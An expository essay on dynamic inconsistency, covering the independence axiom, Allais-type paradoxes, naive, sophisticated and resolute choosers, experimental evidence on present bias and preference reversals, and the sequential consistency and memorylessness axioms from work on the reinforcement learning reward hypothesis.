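# Dynamic inconsistency and sequential consistency: should later choices depend on pasts that never happened?

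## Plans, later choices and the independence axiom

Dynamic inconsistency is a mismatch between what a person plans to choose later and what they choose when the time comes. Some mismatches arise as time passes. In a standard example from *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022), someone prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days but, after 100 days, takes the $100 rather than wait one more day. A mismatch can also arise without impatience, as when a person ranks two courses of action one way before a gamble begins and the opposite way after its first stage goes well, although the prizes are the same and the person has learned only that the gamble is continuing.

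The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the general problem, in which each choice in a series seems to suit a person's concerns but the series as a whole serves those concerns badly. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have studied this problem, and they disagree about whether the person is making a mistake.

Bowling and colleagues mainly study which goals an agent can pursue through reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns to maximise a numerical reward. In an appendix they add an axiom called sequential consistency, which requires an agent to rank two continuations of a history the same way whether that history is certain or only one possibility. They find this axiom much harder to reject than the independence axiom, a long-disputed assumption about choice under risk.

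### Histories, gambles and rankings

A history is the sequence of observations and actions so far. In a card game, a history might consist of seeing a hand, betting, seeing the next card and betting again. A continuation is whatever comes after a history.

When chance affects what happens, a person chooses a probability distribution over histories rather than a single history. The distribution lists the histories that might come about and gives a probability for each. Decision theorists also call it a lottery or a gamble. Two distributions A and B can be mixed into a third, written pA + (1 − p)B, which runs A with probability p and B otherwise.

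A preference is a ranking of such things. Bowling and colleagues take an agent's goal to be just a ranking of distributions over histories; the environment limits which of these distributions the agent can bring about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists understand a preference as a judgement that explains a choice, while a view popular among economists identifies preferences with choices or dispositions to choose. The difference matters to the question of whether anyone can choose against their own preference.

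Expected utility theory assigns each outcome a number, its utility, and ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of those numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses three holidays to explain where the numbers come from. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We can give Cardiff a utility of 1 and Amsterdam a utility of 0. Bangkok's utility is then the chance of Cardiff at which this person finds a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly as good as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok has utility 3/4. The scale measures how far apart the options lie for this person, based on the risks they would take, and only its zero and unit are arbitrary.

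Utility need not be proportional to money. Someone who cares a lot about the first 3,000 and little about the next 1,000 can turn down a gamble with a higher average payout and still maximise expected utility. Simple caution about money is therefore consistent with the theory.

### The independence axiom

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a ranking of gambles has this form exactly when it satisfies four axioms. Completeness means that, given any two gambles, the agent ranks one above the other or ranks them equally. Transitivity means that an agent who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. Continuity means that if a gamble ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is just as good as it.

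The fourth axiom is independence. If an agent prefers A to B, then for any C and any probability p strictly between zero and one, the agent also prefers A with probability p and C otherwise to B with probability p and C otherwise. Bowling and colleagues illustrate this with someone who prefers an apple to a banana and is offered two coins, each with the same probability p of landing heads. Both coins yield chocolate on tails, but on heads the first yields the apple and the second yields the banana. Under independence, the person must prefer the first coin.

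This is intuitively appealing because the two coins yield the same thing on tails, so the choice between them matters only on heads, where one gives an apple and the other a banana. Nobody who flips one of these coins gets both fruit and chocolate, so the choice shouldn't depend on whether bananas go better with chocolate than apples do.

All the same, many people violate the axiom, and do so without feeling foolish. The best-known case is due to the French economist Maurice Allais. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a version with a hundred numbered tickets, one of which somebody draws at random:

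| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, risky | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| First choice, safe | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Second choice, risky | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Second choice, safe | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people pick the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second. But within each choice the last column is the same for both options, and the two choices are identical apart from that column. Independence therefore allows only the safe option both times or the risky option both times. A common defence of the mixed answer is that ending up with nothing is worse after turning down a guaranteed $2,400.

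Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, found the same pattern with bets on a football game. Of 98 Stanford students, 64% preferred a guaranteed $10 to a bet that paid $10 if Stanford failed to win, $30 if it won by a small margin and nothing if it won by a large one. The experimenters then removed the $10 for a failure to win from both options, and 66% chose the bet with the $30 prize. The most common pair of choices, made by 46% of the students, was the guaranteed $10 first and the $30 bet second, which violates independence.

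### Trees, plans and three kinds of chooser

To represent choices made over time, decision theorists draw a tree with points where the agent chooses, points where chance determines what happens next, and an outcome at the end of each branch. A plan (or strategy) specifies an action for every choice point the agent might reach. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, use the fact that each plan yields one probability distribution over final outcomes. A whole tree can therefore be treated as a single choice among gambles, made at the start.

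But when the agent reaches a later choice point, it may depart from the plan. The standard illustration is Ulysses, whose ship must pass the island of the Sirens. Before sailing, he would most like to hear the Sirens while unbound and then continue home to Ithaca. But he knows that anyone who hears their song wants to stay for good. He can instead have his crew tie him to the mast, which is humiliating but gets him home.

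A naive chooser plans without foreseeing a later change of mind. A naive Ulysses compares the three routes, likes "unbound, then home" best, sets off unbound and never leaves the island. A sophisticated chooser foresees the change and plans around it. A sophisticated Ulysses rules out "unbound, then home" because he knows he will not carry it out, and he prefers the mast of the two routes that remain. A resolute chooser carries out the original plan despite the change of mind. A resolute Ulysses hears the song, wants to stay, and sails home anyway.

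That kind of resolve seems unrealistic for Ulysses, but its defenders do not base their argument on him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the song changes his attitudes, whereas resolute choice is meant for people whose attitudes stay the same but who violate independence. The entry also raises doubts about whether the proposal makes sense even for them. If a preference is an all-things-considered judgement about what to choose now, it is hard to see what choosing against it would mean. And if someone cares about keeping to a plan, that concern belongs in the description of the outcomes.

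Three further terms pick out what an orderly chooser might respect.

A person is dynamically consistent if, on reaching a choice, they do what they had planned to do there. Someone who decides at breakfast to take the bus home if it rains, and does so when it rains, is dynamically consistent in that respect.

In decision theory, consequentialism means basing each choice on what can still happen and ignoring risks that did not materialise. It is distinct from the ethical doctrine of the same name. Two consequentialist card players with the same tastes, hand and stakes play alike, even if one of them was nearly eliminated in the previous round. In Gul and Lantto's version, which is stated for decision trees, the best action at a last choice point is the same in every tree that contains it.

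Reduction means caring only about the final probabilities of outcomes, not the stages in which chance is resolved. A coin toss whose winner gets a second toss for a prize is then worth exactly as much as a single draw with a 25% chance of that prize. *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility*, a paper on games and dynamic choice, uses this calculation, multiplying the probabilities along each branch and treating the result as one lottery.

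### A sure 3,000 or a chance of 4,000

A game has two stages. With probability 75%, it ends at once and the player gets nothing. With probability 25%, the player reaches a choice between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000.

The player can plan what to do if they reach the choice point: take the 3,000 or gamble. The first plan gives a 25% chance of 3,000, and the second gives a 20% chance of 4,000, because 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20. Suppose the player prefers the second plan beforehand but prefers the sure 3,000 on reaching the choice point. Many people have both preferences when experimenters ask about each choice separately.

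The two preferences together violate independence. Let A be the sure 3,000, B the 80% chance of 4,000, C nothing, and p 25%. The player prefers A to B, so by independence the player should also prefer a 25% chance of A to a 25% chance of B, with nothing otherwise in both cases. These gambles are a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, and the player prefers the second.

No choice of utilities fits both preferences. If the utility of nothing is zero, preferring the sure 3,000 means that u(3,000) is greater than 0.80 × u(4,000). Multiplying both sides by 0.25 makes 0.25 × u(3,000) greater than 0.20 × u(4,000), so an expected utility maximiser must also prefer the first plan. They can have any attitude to risk, but must apply it to both choices.

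Other ways of valuing gambles do yield the pattern. Tversky and Kahneman replace each probability with a decision weight, the influence that the probability has on the value of the gamble. They had 25 graduate students choose, over three one-hour sessions, between gambles and sure sums of money, and fitted a curve to the answers. For gains the weight of a probability p is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

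and the median student had γ = 0.61. That makes the weight of an 80% chance about 0.61, of a 25% chance about 0.29 and of a 20% chance about 0.26. Certainty keeps its full weight of 1. If value is simply money times weight, the numbers are these:

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| At the choice point | 3,000 × 1 = 3,000 | 4,000 × 0.61 = 2,440 |
| Beforehand, as one gamble | 3,000 × 0.29 = 870 | 4,000 × 0.26 = 1,040 |

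In both rows, the riskier option's chance of winning is one fifth lower than the safer option's. But going from certainty to 80% reduces the weight by 0.39, while going from 25% to 20% reduces it by only 0.03, which the larger prize easily makes up for. Neither result changes in Tversky and Kahneman's full model, where the value of money also rises slightly less than in proportion to the amount (they raise the amount to the power 0.88).

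The three kinds of chooser now part company, even if all of them value gambles by these weights.

| Chooser | Plan beforehand | Choice on getting there | Chances seen from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Gamble | Sure 3,000 | 25% of 3,000 |
| Sophisticated | Sure 3,000 | Sure 3,000 | 25% of 3,000 |
| Resolute | Gamble | Gamble | 20% of 4,000 |

The naive player starts with a plan worth 1,040 but ends up following one worth 870. The sophisticated player also ends up with 870 but foresees this, and would accept a smaller prize in return for being committed to the gamble, since a 20% chance of 3,400 with no way to back out is worth 884 to this player. The resolute player gets the full 1,040 but has to turn down a sure 3,000 for a gamble worth 2,440 at that moment.

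Nobody with this pair of preferences can satisfy dynamic consistency, consequentialism and reduction together. Suppose the player would take the 3,000 if that choice were the whole game. Consequentialism then requires the player to take it after surviving the 75% risk, and dynamic consistency requires the player to have planned to do so. Reduction treats that plan as a 25% chance of 3,000, so the player must prefer this to a 20% chance of 4,000, as independence requires. Gul and Lantto credit the general result to the economist Peter Hammond. They also report the economist Mark Machina's reply that consequentialism brings in the assumption that people with such preferences reject.

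Two questions remain. The first is whether a later choice may depend on something that did not happen, in this case a 75% chance of winning nothing that the player has already escaped. The second is whether it would be better to give up independence or sequential consistency, if one of them must be given up.

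## Evidence that people reverse their choices as a date approaches

The person who plans to wait for $110 on day 101, but takes $100 on day 100, has reversed their preference as the date approached. Whether people do this is a separate question from whether doing it violates sequential consistency. Psychologists and economists have looked for such reversals since the 1970s and found them in many people, but they disagree about how many of the reversals come from impatience.

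### Three ways to discount a delayed reward

Economists describe impatience with a discount factor, a number that shrinks the value of a reward according to how long someone has to wait for it. Under exponential discounting, each day of waiting multiplies the value by the same factor δ. If value is proportional to money, x dollars in t days are worth

x × δ^t.

With 100 days to go, the person compares 110 × δ^101 with 100 × δ^100. Dividing both by δ^100 gives 110 × δ and 100, the same two values they compare on day 100. If δ is above 100/110, or about 0.91, they prefer to wait on both dates, and if it is lower they prefer the $100 on both dates, so no value of δ produces a reversal. More generally, Cheung (2024) points out that the passing of time alone never changes an exponential discounter's preferences.

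Hyperbolic discounting makes each extra day matter less, in proportion, than the day before. In the version that Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012), in *Four days later in Cincinnati*, credit to the psychologist James Mazur, x dollars in t days are worth

x / (1 + kt),

where a larger k means more impatience. On day 100 the person compares $100 with 110/(1 + k), and takes the $100 if k is above 0.1 a day. With 100 days to go, they compare 100/(1 + 100k) with 110/(1 + 101k). Cross-multiplying shows that the second is larger whenever 10 + 900k is positive, which is always true. So anyone with k above 0.1 plans to wait and then doesn't. The change of mind comes 10 − 1/k days before the smaller reward is due, which for k = 0.2 is five days before.

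Behavioural economists mostly use a simpler formula, called quasi-hyperbolic or beta-delta discounting. An immediate reward keeps its full value, while x dollars after any delay are worth

β × δ^t × x,

with β below 1. The factor β is a one-time penalty for not being immediate, and it is the same for a day's delay as for a year's. With 100 days to go, both rewards carry the penalty, so it cancels out. On day 100 only the $110 carries it. If δ is 1, the person therefore prefers the $110 from a distance and takes the $100 on the day whenever β is below about 0.91. Economists call this extra pull of immediate rewards present bias.

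| | $100, seen 100 days ahead | $110, seen 100 days ahead | $100 on day 100 | $110, seen on day 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.99 | 36.60 | 39.86 | 100 | 108.90 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 | 4.76 | 5.19 | 100 | 91.67 |
| Beta-delta, β = 0.9, δ = 1 | 90 | 99 | 100 | 99 |

The hyperbolic row shows how impatient someone must be for that formula to produce a reversal over a single day. A person with k = 0.2 would accept less than $5 today instead of $100 in 100 days, and a person at the threshold of k = 0.1 would accept about $9. The beta-delta formula produces the same reversal for someone who is barely impatient when both rewards lie in the future.

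The economist Robert Strotz modelled this kind of conflict between plans and later choices in the 1950s and considered how people might plan around it.

### Questions asked on a single day

The first experiments to show a reversal used rats and pigeons. George Ainslie later found that a substantial number of people preferred $50 immediately to $100 in six months, but did not prefer $50 in three months to $100 in nine months.

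In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler reported that people found $15 at once as good as $30 in three months, $60 in a year or $100 in three years. These answers imply annual discount rates of 277%, 139% and 63%, whereas an exponential discounter would have a single rate. A single hyperbola fits the answers better, though not exactly, since k is 0.33 a month from the first answer and 0.16 from the last. Even the highest k, from the first answer, is only about 0.01 a day, a tenth of what a hyperbolic discounter needs to reverse a choice between $100 and $110 a day later.

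Keren and Roelofsma found a particularly large effect in 1995 when they offered people a choice between a smaller reward and a larger one four weeks later. When the smaller reward was available at once, 82% preferred it, but only 37% did when it was 26 weeks away. Read and colleagues count studies by Green, Fristoe and Myerson and by Kirby and Herrnstein among the many with similar results, though they also list some that do not fit the pattern.

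All these people answered at a single point in time, so nobody had the chance to change their mind. Researchers inferred that those who preferred the larger, later reward when the smaller one was 26 weeks away would switch to the smaller one once the 26 weeks had passed. That does not follow, as Read and colleagues show with a teenager who wants to buy his girlfriend a birthday present in three weeks' time. He prefers $100 now to $110 in four weeks, because the $110 would come too late. He also prefers $110 in 30 weeks to $100 in 26 weeks, because both come after the birthday. He has no reason to change this second answer when week 26 arrives, even though his two answers together look like present bias.

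### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that this inference runs together. In the $100 and $110 example they come to this:

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Stationarity | Asked today, the person makes the same choice between today and tomorrow as between day 100 and day 101 |
| Time invariance | The person makes the same choice between "now" and "tomorrow" whether the question comes today or on day 100 |
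| Time consistency | The person makes the same choice between day 100 and day 101 whether the question comes today or on day 100 |

Any two of the properties imply the third. Suppose someone's preferences are stationary and time invariant. Stationarity means that their choice today between days 100 and 101 matches their choice today between now and tomorrow. Time invariance means that they will make the same choice between now and tomorrow on day 100. On that day, "now" and "tomorrow" are days 100 and 101, so they choose as they had planned. The other two proofs work the same way.

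A study that asks all its questions on one day can only test stationarity. Researchers have to assume time invariance to conclude from a failure of stationarity that people will abandon their plans, and in most of the literature they did so without checking. Unlike stationarity, time consistency also looks like a requirement of good sense. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds some intuitive appeal in time consistency and none in stationarity. He describes someone whose preferences about having wine on a particular day violate stationarity, although they never disagree with their future self about that day.

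Halevy tested all three properties on first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. The students had to attend weekly tutorials anyway, so collecting money later took no extra effort. In the first week they chose between $100 that day and various amounts, from $99 to $110, a week later. They also chose between $100 in four weeks and the same range of amounts in five weeks. Four weeks later they chose again, between $100 that day and the larger amounts a week later. They also answered parallel questions about $10, and most received their payment from that set. Halevy recorded the amount at which each student became willing to wait. In the main experiment, 117 students gave usable answers. Another 59 took part in a version with a five-week gap, in which they did not know beforehand that they would choose again.

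| Properties that the student's choices satisfied | Main experiment | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 35% | 37% |
| Time consistency only | 13% | 5% |
| Stationarity only | 21% | 20% |
| Time invariance only | 10% | 10% |
| None | 21% | 27% |

So 48% of the students in the main experiment and 42% in the second version stuck exactly to their earlier choices. Ignoring differences of one dollar raises the figures to 60% and 56%. The students who satisfied only stationarity answered consistently in the first week but later changed their minds, which a study that collected every answer on one day would have missed. Such a study would also have made the students who satisfied only time consistency seem likely to break their plans, although they kept to them.

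The standard beta-delta discounter has a fixed β, so belongs among the students who satisfied only time invariance. Only three of the 117 students and five of the 59 were in that group and leaned towards immediate money. Of the 61 students in the main experiment who changed their minds, 37 became less patient and 24 more patient. Halevy could not rule out that the true split is even.

Some of these changes probably reflect a shortage of cash. In the main experiment, 25 students took the immediate $100 at every amount on at least one list, and only four of them were time invariant. Someone who happens to be short of cash on the day of the second session will look present-biased, and someone short of cash on the day of the first will look like the opposite. *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting* (2015), which reports a field experiment, similarly concludes that where people are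 short of cash, a failure of stationarity or of time consistency is not enough on its own to identify hyperbolic discounting.

### Asking the same people again about money and snacks

Ainslie and Haendel ran an early test of this kind in 1983 with 23 patients in a substance abuse programme. On a Monday, patients chose between a sum of money that Friday and 25% more the following Monday. On the Friday, they could change their choice. Patients switched to the earlier money 26 times and to the later money four times. But the first choice was never binding, and anyone who took part in several rounds would have noticed that.

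Sayman and Öncüler (2009) used nearly the same design with 38 MBA students and got the opposite result, with 29 switches towards the sooner money and 66 towards the later. Read and colleagues suspect that both results arose because participants talked to each other, since those in each study saw one another every day. Recovering addicts discussing the weekend may well push each other towards Friday's cash, while business students may talk each other into waiting for the better return.

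Read and colleagues therefore ran two experiments by email, in which people chose alone. In the first, 128 people answered on four successive Tuesdays. In the first week, 47% preferred £20 within a day to £21 in a week, while only 38% or 39% chose the sooner sum from the three pairs that lay further ahead. Researchers had taken this familiar same-day pattern as a sign of future reversals. But when those three pairs became immediate, 41%, 37% and 39% chose the sooner sum, so there was almost no overall shift towards it as the dates approached.

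In the second experiment, 201 people in the United States chose between a $20 gift certificate in three weeks and a $21 certificate in five weeks. Three weeks later, the experimenters unexpectedly let them choose again, and arranged for anyone who now wanted the $20 certificate to receive it within the hour.

| Study | Choice | Switches to sooner option | Switches to later option |
|---|---|---|---|
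| Ainslie and Haendel | Money, three days apart | 26 | 4 |
| Sayman and Öncüler | Money | 29 | 66 |
| Read and colleagues, first experiment | Money, a week apart | 44 | 42 |
| Read and colleagues, second experiment | Gift certificates, two weeks apart | 19 | 20 |

Some defenders of hyperbolic discounting replied that the respondents had remembered their first answers and repeated them. But many respondents switched, and memory can't explain why they switched equally often in both directions. A better reply is that an extra pound or dollar is a small temptation, and that people do not consume money at the moment they receive it.

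Food is different in that respect. In an earlier study by Read and van Leeuwen, 200 people chose a snack a week in advance and again just before eating it. Seventy switched from fruit to junk food and five switched the other way. Hunger also had a large effect on the advance choices. Of the 50 people who were hungry on both occasions, 39 chose junk food in advance, compared with 13 of the 50 who were full both times.

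### Real effort

Choices between payments are an awkward way to study impatience, because they may not show when people want to consume. Someone who can borrow and save should take whichever payment is worth more at market interest rates and spend it whenever they like. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, avoided this problem by having people schedule unpleasant work, which can't be saved or borrowed like money.

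They recruited 102 people at the University of California, Berkeley, for a seven-week experiment. Participants transcribed blurry Greek letters and completed rows of the video game Tetris, at a little under a minute per task. In week 1, they divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3 at several exchange rates. At a rate of 1 to 0.5, for example, each task a participant took on in week 2 removed half a task from week 3. In week 2 they divided the tasks again, without seeing their earlier answers. One decision from either week, picked at random, then determined the actual workload. Everyone who completed the programme received $100 at the end, so choices about work did not affect pay.

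The 80 people in the main sample assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to week 2 when they chose a week ahead, and 24.1 when week 2 had arrived. Augenblick and colleagues estimate β at 0.89 for effort. Seventy-five of these people also divided cash between dates, with payment on the spot, and the estimates of β for money are between 0.97 and 0.99. If a β below 0.99 counts as present bias, 56% were present-biased about work and 33% about money. People's β for work was almost uncorrelated with their β for money (−0.05), so it is hard to regard either as a general trait of the person.

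Halevy raises two objections to the comparison. Participants first made their decisions about work in a laboratory and later made them online, so the setting changed along with the date. The random draw also made each decision's consequences uncertain, and people with the common preference for certainty may be inconsistent for that reason alone.

Results for money depend on who takes part and how quickly they get paid. Augenblick and colleagues report that a field experiment by Giné and colleagues, which was careful about transaction costs and the reliability of payments, found almost equal numbers of present-biased and future-biased choices. But Cheung, Tymula and Wang found strong present bias for both money and food among 697 low-income high school students in China. On the sooner date, students chose to receive 7% more money and 4.2% more food that day than they had chosen in advance.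 Cheung and colleagues suggest that other studies may have missed present bias for money because their participants were better off and had little trouble with self-control.

The speed of payment may also affect how much present bias experiments find. To make sooner and later payments equally convenient, many experimenters delivered even the "immediate" money a few hours after the session. *How Soon is Now?*, an experiment with 494 people in Kenya, tested whether such short delays hide present bias by comparing payment straight after the session with payment at the end of the business day. The delays can't be the whole explanation for weak present bias, since Augenblick and colleagues handed out cash on the spot and still found very little.

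### How large present bias is

Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, pooled 220 estimates of β from 28 articles on experiments in which people divided a budget between two dates. People are present-biased on average, but the estimates vary a lot between studies. The type of reward accounts for more of the variation than anything else. Imai and colleagues also found modest signs that researchers were more likely to report results showing present bias.

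The broadest recent estimates come from *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025), which covers 86 studies. The average β for money, after correction for selective reporting, is 0.938 (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972). For other rewards it is 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857), and they found no sign of selective reporting in those estimates. Present bias for effort is stronger than for money but weaker than for rewards such as food.

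These averages imply different choices in the original example. If δ is 1, someone with a β of 0.938 takes $100 now only if the alternative is less than about $107 tomorrow, so they would wait for the $110 as planned. Someone with a β of 0.750 takes an immediate reward unless the later one is at least a third larger, so they would reverse and take the $100. The average person therefore probably keeps to the plan in the example that textbooks and papers usually give, with modest sums of money a day apart, and reversals are easier to find with snacks and chores.

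The confidence intervals measure uncertainty about the average, and individual people vary much more widely than that. In the experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, 29% of participants chose to do more work when the day came than they had planned. The average β can be below 1 even if a large minority of people never reverse their choices and another large minority reverse them in the unexpected direction.

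Newer work suggests that the usual methods may understate present bias. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, choosing either two days ahead or when the work was about to start. Most experiments carry out only one of a participant's many choices, so giving in to temptation is unlikely to have any effect. Reddinger included a decision that was certain to take effect immediately, and found far greater present bias there.

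### Uncertainty about later payment

A promised reward may never arrive, and this can make a perfectly steady person look hyperbolic. Suppose a reward has some constant daily risk λ of vanishing. The chance that it is still there after t days is then e^(−λt), which is the exponential formula. Now suppose the person doesn't know λ, and thinks low values likelier than high ones, with probability density (1/k)e^(−λ/k), whose average is k. Averaging over the possible values gives

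∫ e^(−λt) × (1/k) × e^(−λ/k) dλ = 1/(1 + kt),

with the integral running over all positive λ. That is exactly the hyperbolic formula, although the person has no impatience at all.

This result, due to Peter Sozou, explains same-day answers but predicts that people will not change their minds. With k = 0.2 again, $110 tomorrow has an 83% chance of arriving when someone first hears of the offer, so it is worth $91.67 and they would take $100 today instead. By day 100 of a long-standing offer, the reward has survived long enough to show that the risk is probably low. The chance that it survives one more day is now 21/21.2, or 99%, so the $110 is worth about $109 and they wait, as they had planned. In Halevy's terms, this person violates stationarity and time invariance but is time consistent. About half of the students in Halevy's main experiment who satisfied only time consistency fit this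 description, because they were more impatient about immediate money than about distant money.

Risk can also affect these choices because people give special weight to certainty, the same tendency that led many to prefer a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. Andreoni and Sprenger, as summarised by Augenblick and colleagues, found that people favoured a sooner payment when it was certain and the later one had only an 80% chance of arriving. When the chances were 50% for the sooner payment and 40% for the later one, people appeared more patient, although the ratio between the chances was the same. An immediate payment is usually also the only certain one, so an apparent preference for the present may partly reflect a preference for certainty. Reddinger's result suggests the same, but it concerns choices that people actually revised.

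### Changing circumstances

People also change their minds because something has happened. Read and colleagues asked their second group of respondents to explain their choices. One who had switched to the immediate certificate had just given notice at work and felt short of money. Another had remembered that her husband's birthday was coming up.

New knowledge can have the same effect. Christensen-Szalanski found in 1984 that many women who had planned to give birth without anaesthesia asked for it once labour became painful. Almost all of them were first-time mothers, who had reason to underestimate the pain, while women who had given birth before mostly kept to their plans. Other researchers often cite this as a case of hyperbolic discounting, but if a stronger pull towards immediate relief were the cause, more of the experienced mothers should have changed their minds too.

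Changes in circumstances need not cancel out over time. People can easily name what they need money for this week but have only a vague idea of what they will need it for in two months. Read and colleagues suggest that as needs become specific, they give people more reason to choose the sooner reward. People would then become less patient on average even if the passing of time had no direct effect on them.

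### The difficulty of the calculation

In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) argue that much of the hyperbolic pattern comes from mistakes in difficult calculations. In their main test, they replaced a payment in 12 months with an immediate payment of, say, $50 "shrunk" 12 times by 4%. The correct value is $50 × 0.96^12, or $30.64, and anyone who names a different figure stands to lose money. Because there is no delay, time preferences can't affect the answer.

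People's valuations still followed a hyperbola. They undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued payments that shrank many times. A standard beta-delta analysis of these answers gives a β of 0.85, which an economist would normally read as clear present bias. Implied impatience also fell as payments shrank more times, 86% as strongly as it fell with longer delays among people who answered ordinary questions about waiting. People who made larger errors with shrinking payments tended to give similar answers about delayed ones (a correlation of 0.34).

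Two further tests support this. Enke and colleagues asked people how sure they were of their own valuations and gave them some questions twice. Impatience declined only a tenth as steeply among answers that people were sure of and repeated consistently as among the rest. Answers also became more hyperbolic when the researchers presented amounts or dates as arithmetic problems with a 25-second limit. A weakness is that the questions about delayed money were hypothetical, but the link with uncertainty reappeared when people chose between real vouchers for food deliveries.

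Difficulty in judging long delays can give the curve the wrong shape even when a person doesn't prefer immediate rewards as such. To isolate that preference, Enke and colleagues moved both payments several months into the future while keeping the gap between them the same. People then became more patient by about four percentage points a year. With shrinking payments, the effect was the opposite, and people who doubted their answers showed the effect no more strongly than those who did not. So difficulty explains most of the curve but not this small extra preference for immediate payment. This evidence still concerns stationarity, since people answered both questions in one sitting. Only experiments that return to the same people can show whether they later abandon their plans.

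## What the sequential consistency axiom says and implies

Sequential consistency, as Bowling and colleagues write it, does not forbid the $100 and $110 reversal, although they bring up the reversal right after stating the axiom. The axiom restricts how someone ranks futures when they don't yet know which history will come about, and nothing is uncertain in the $100 and $110 example. Memorylessness, another axiom from the same paper, comes much closer to forbidding the reversal.

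### When a goal can be a reward

In the paper, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023, Bowling and colleagues examine Richard Sutton's hypothesis that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected total of a numerical reward, known as the reward hypothesis. They work out exactly which goals fit that description.

A history is a sequence of transitions, each consisting of an observation and the action that follows it. If t is a transition and A is a gamble over histories, t·A is the gamble that starts with t and then continues as A does. Similarly, h·A is a longer history h followed by A.

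The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms already give every history a utility, so a designer could reward the agent at each step with the amount by which the latest transition raised that utility. But calculating this amount may require the whole history. Reinforcement learning mostly uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest transition. To guarantee that a Markov reward exists, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It gives each transition t a number γ(t) from 0 to 1 and requires the agent to be indifferent between these two gambles:

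| | With probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) | With probability γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) |
|---|---|---|
| One gamble | t·A | B |
| The other gamble | t·B | A |

If γ(t) is 1, both gambles are fifty-fifty. One delays A by a transition and the other delays B, and the agent must not mind which, even if it likes A far more than B. In terms of utility, the axiom means that

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)).

So if A is better than B by 10 units and γ(t) is 0.9, t·A is better than t·B by 9. Now let B be the empty history, with a utility of zero, and write r(t) for the utility of t alone. The equation becomes

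u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(A),

which is the usual formula in reinforcement learning: a reward now plus the discounted value of everything that follows. Bowling and colleagues prove that a goal has a Markov reward of this kind exactly when it satisfies all five axioms.

Memorylessness comes from *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022). It requires an agent to prefer A to B exactly when it prefers t·A to t·B, so putting the same past t before two continuations never changes which one it prefers. In the paper's example, an agent can reach a midpoint by either of two routes and then chooses between two endings. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow it to prefer one ending after the first route and the other after the second. An agent with those preferences has to remember which route it took. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh argue that if the present state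 contains everything relevant to predicting the future, it should also contain everything needed to compare futures.

Temporal γ-indifference and memorylessness are nearly equivalent. Multiplying by a positive γ(t) and adding r(t) preserves the order of utilities, so temporal γ-indifference implies memorylessness whenever γ(t) is above zero. (A γ(t) of zero gives no weight to later events, which is how reinforcement learning marks the end of an episode.) Conversely, Bowling and colleagues show that memorylessness and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms together imply temporal γ-indifference if γ(t) may exceed 1.

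Many sensible preferences violate memorylessness. Someone may prefer curry to pasta for dinner, except on days when they had curry for lunch. They can still maximise expected utility, but they have to assign utilities to whole days rather than single meals.

### The axiom

Sequential consistency is not one of the five axioms. It appears in Appendix F, which deals with agents that have several objectives, as a further restriction that we may want to place on goals. For all gambles A, B and C and every history h, the agent

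prefers h·A to h·B exactly when it prefers C[h→A] to C[h→B].

Here C is a gamble over complete histories, such as the one that results from following a plan in an uncertain world. C[h→A] is the same gamble, except that it produces h followed by A wherever C would have produced a history starting with h.

In the game with a 75% risk of ending at once, let h be surviving that risk, A the sure 3,000, and B the 80% chance of 4,000. Then h·A is a game in which the player is certain to survive and gets 3,000. C[h→A] is the original game with the plan of taking the 3,000, so it gives a 75% chance of nothing and a 25% chance of surviving and getting 3,000. Under the axiom, a player who would prefer A to B if survival were certain must also prefer planning on A to planning on B in the original game.

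The axiom allows preferences to depend on the actual past. The agent has been through h in both comparisons, so someone who had curry for lunch may take that into account when ranking dinners. But their ranking must not depend on whether the canteen might have served pasta instead.

Independence implies sequential consistency, as Bowling and colleagues point out. Let q be the probability that C produces a history starting with h, and let D be the gamble over the histories that C produces otherwise. Then

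C[h→A] = q(h·A) + (1 − q)D,

C[h→B] = q(h·B) + (1 − q)D.

If q is strictly between 0 and 1, independence implies that the agent prefers the first of these gambles exactly when it prefers h·A to h·B, which is what the axiom requires. If q is 1, there is no D, and the two halves of the axiom are the same comparison.

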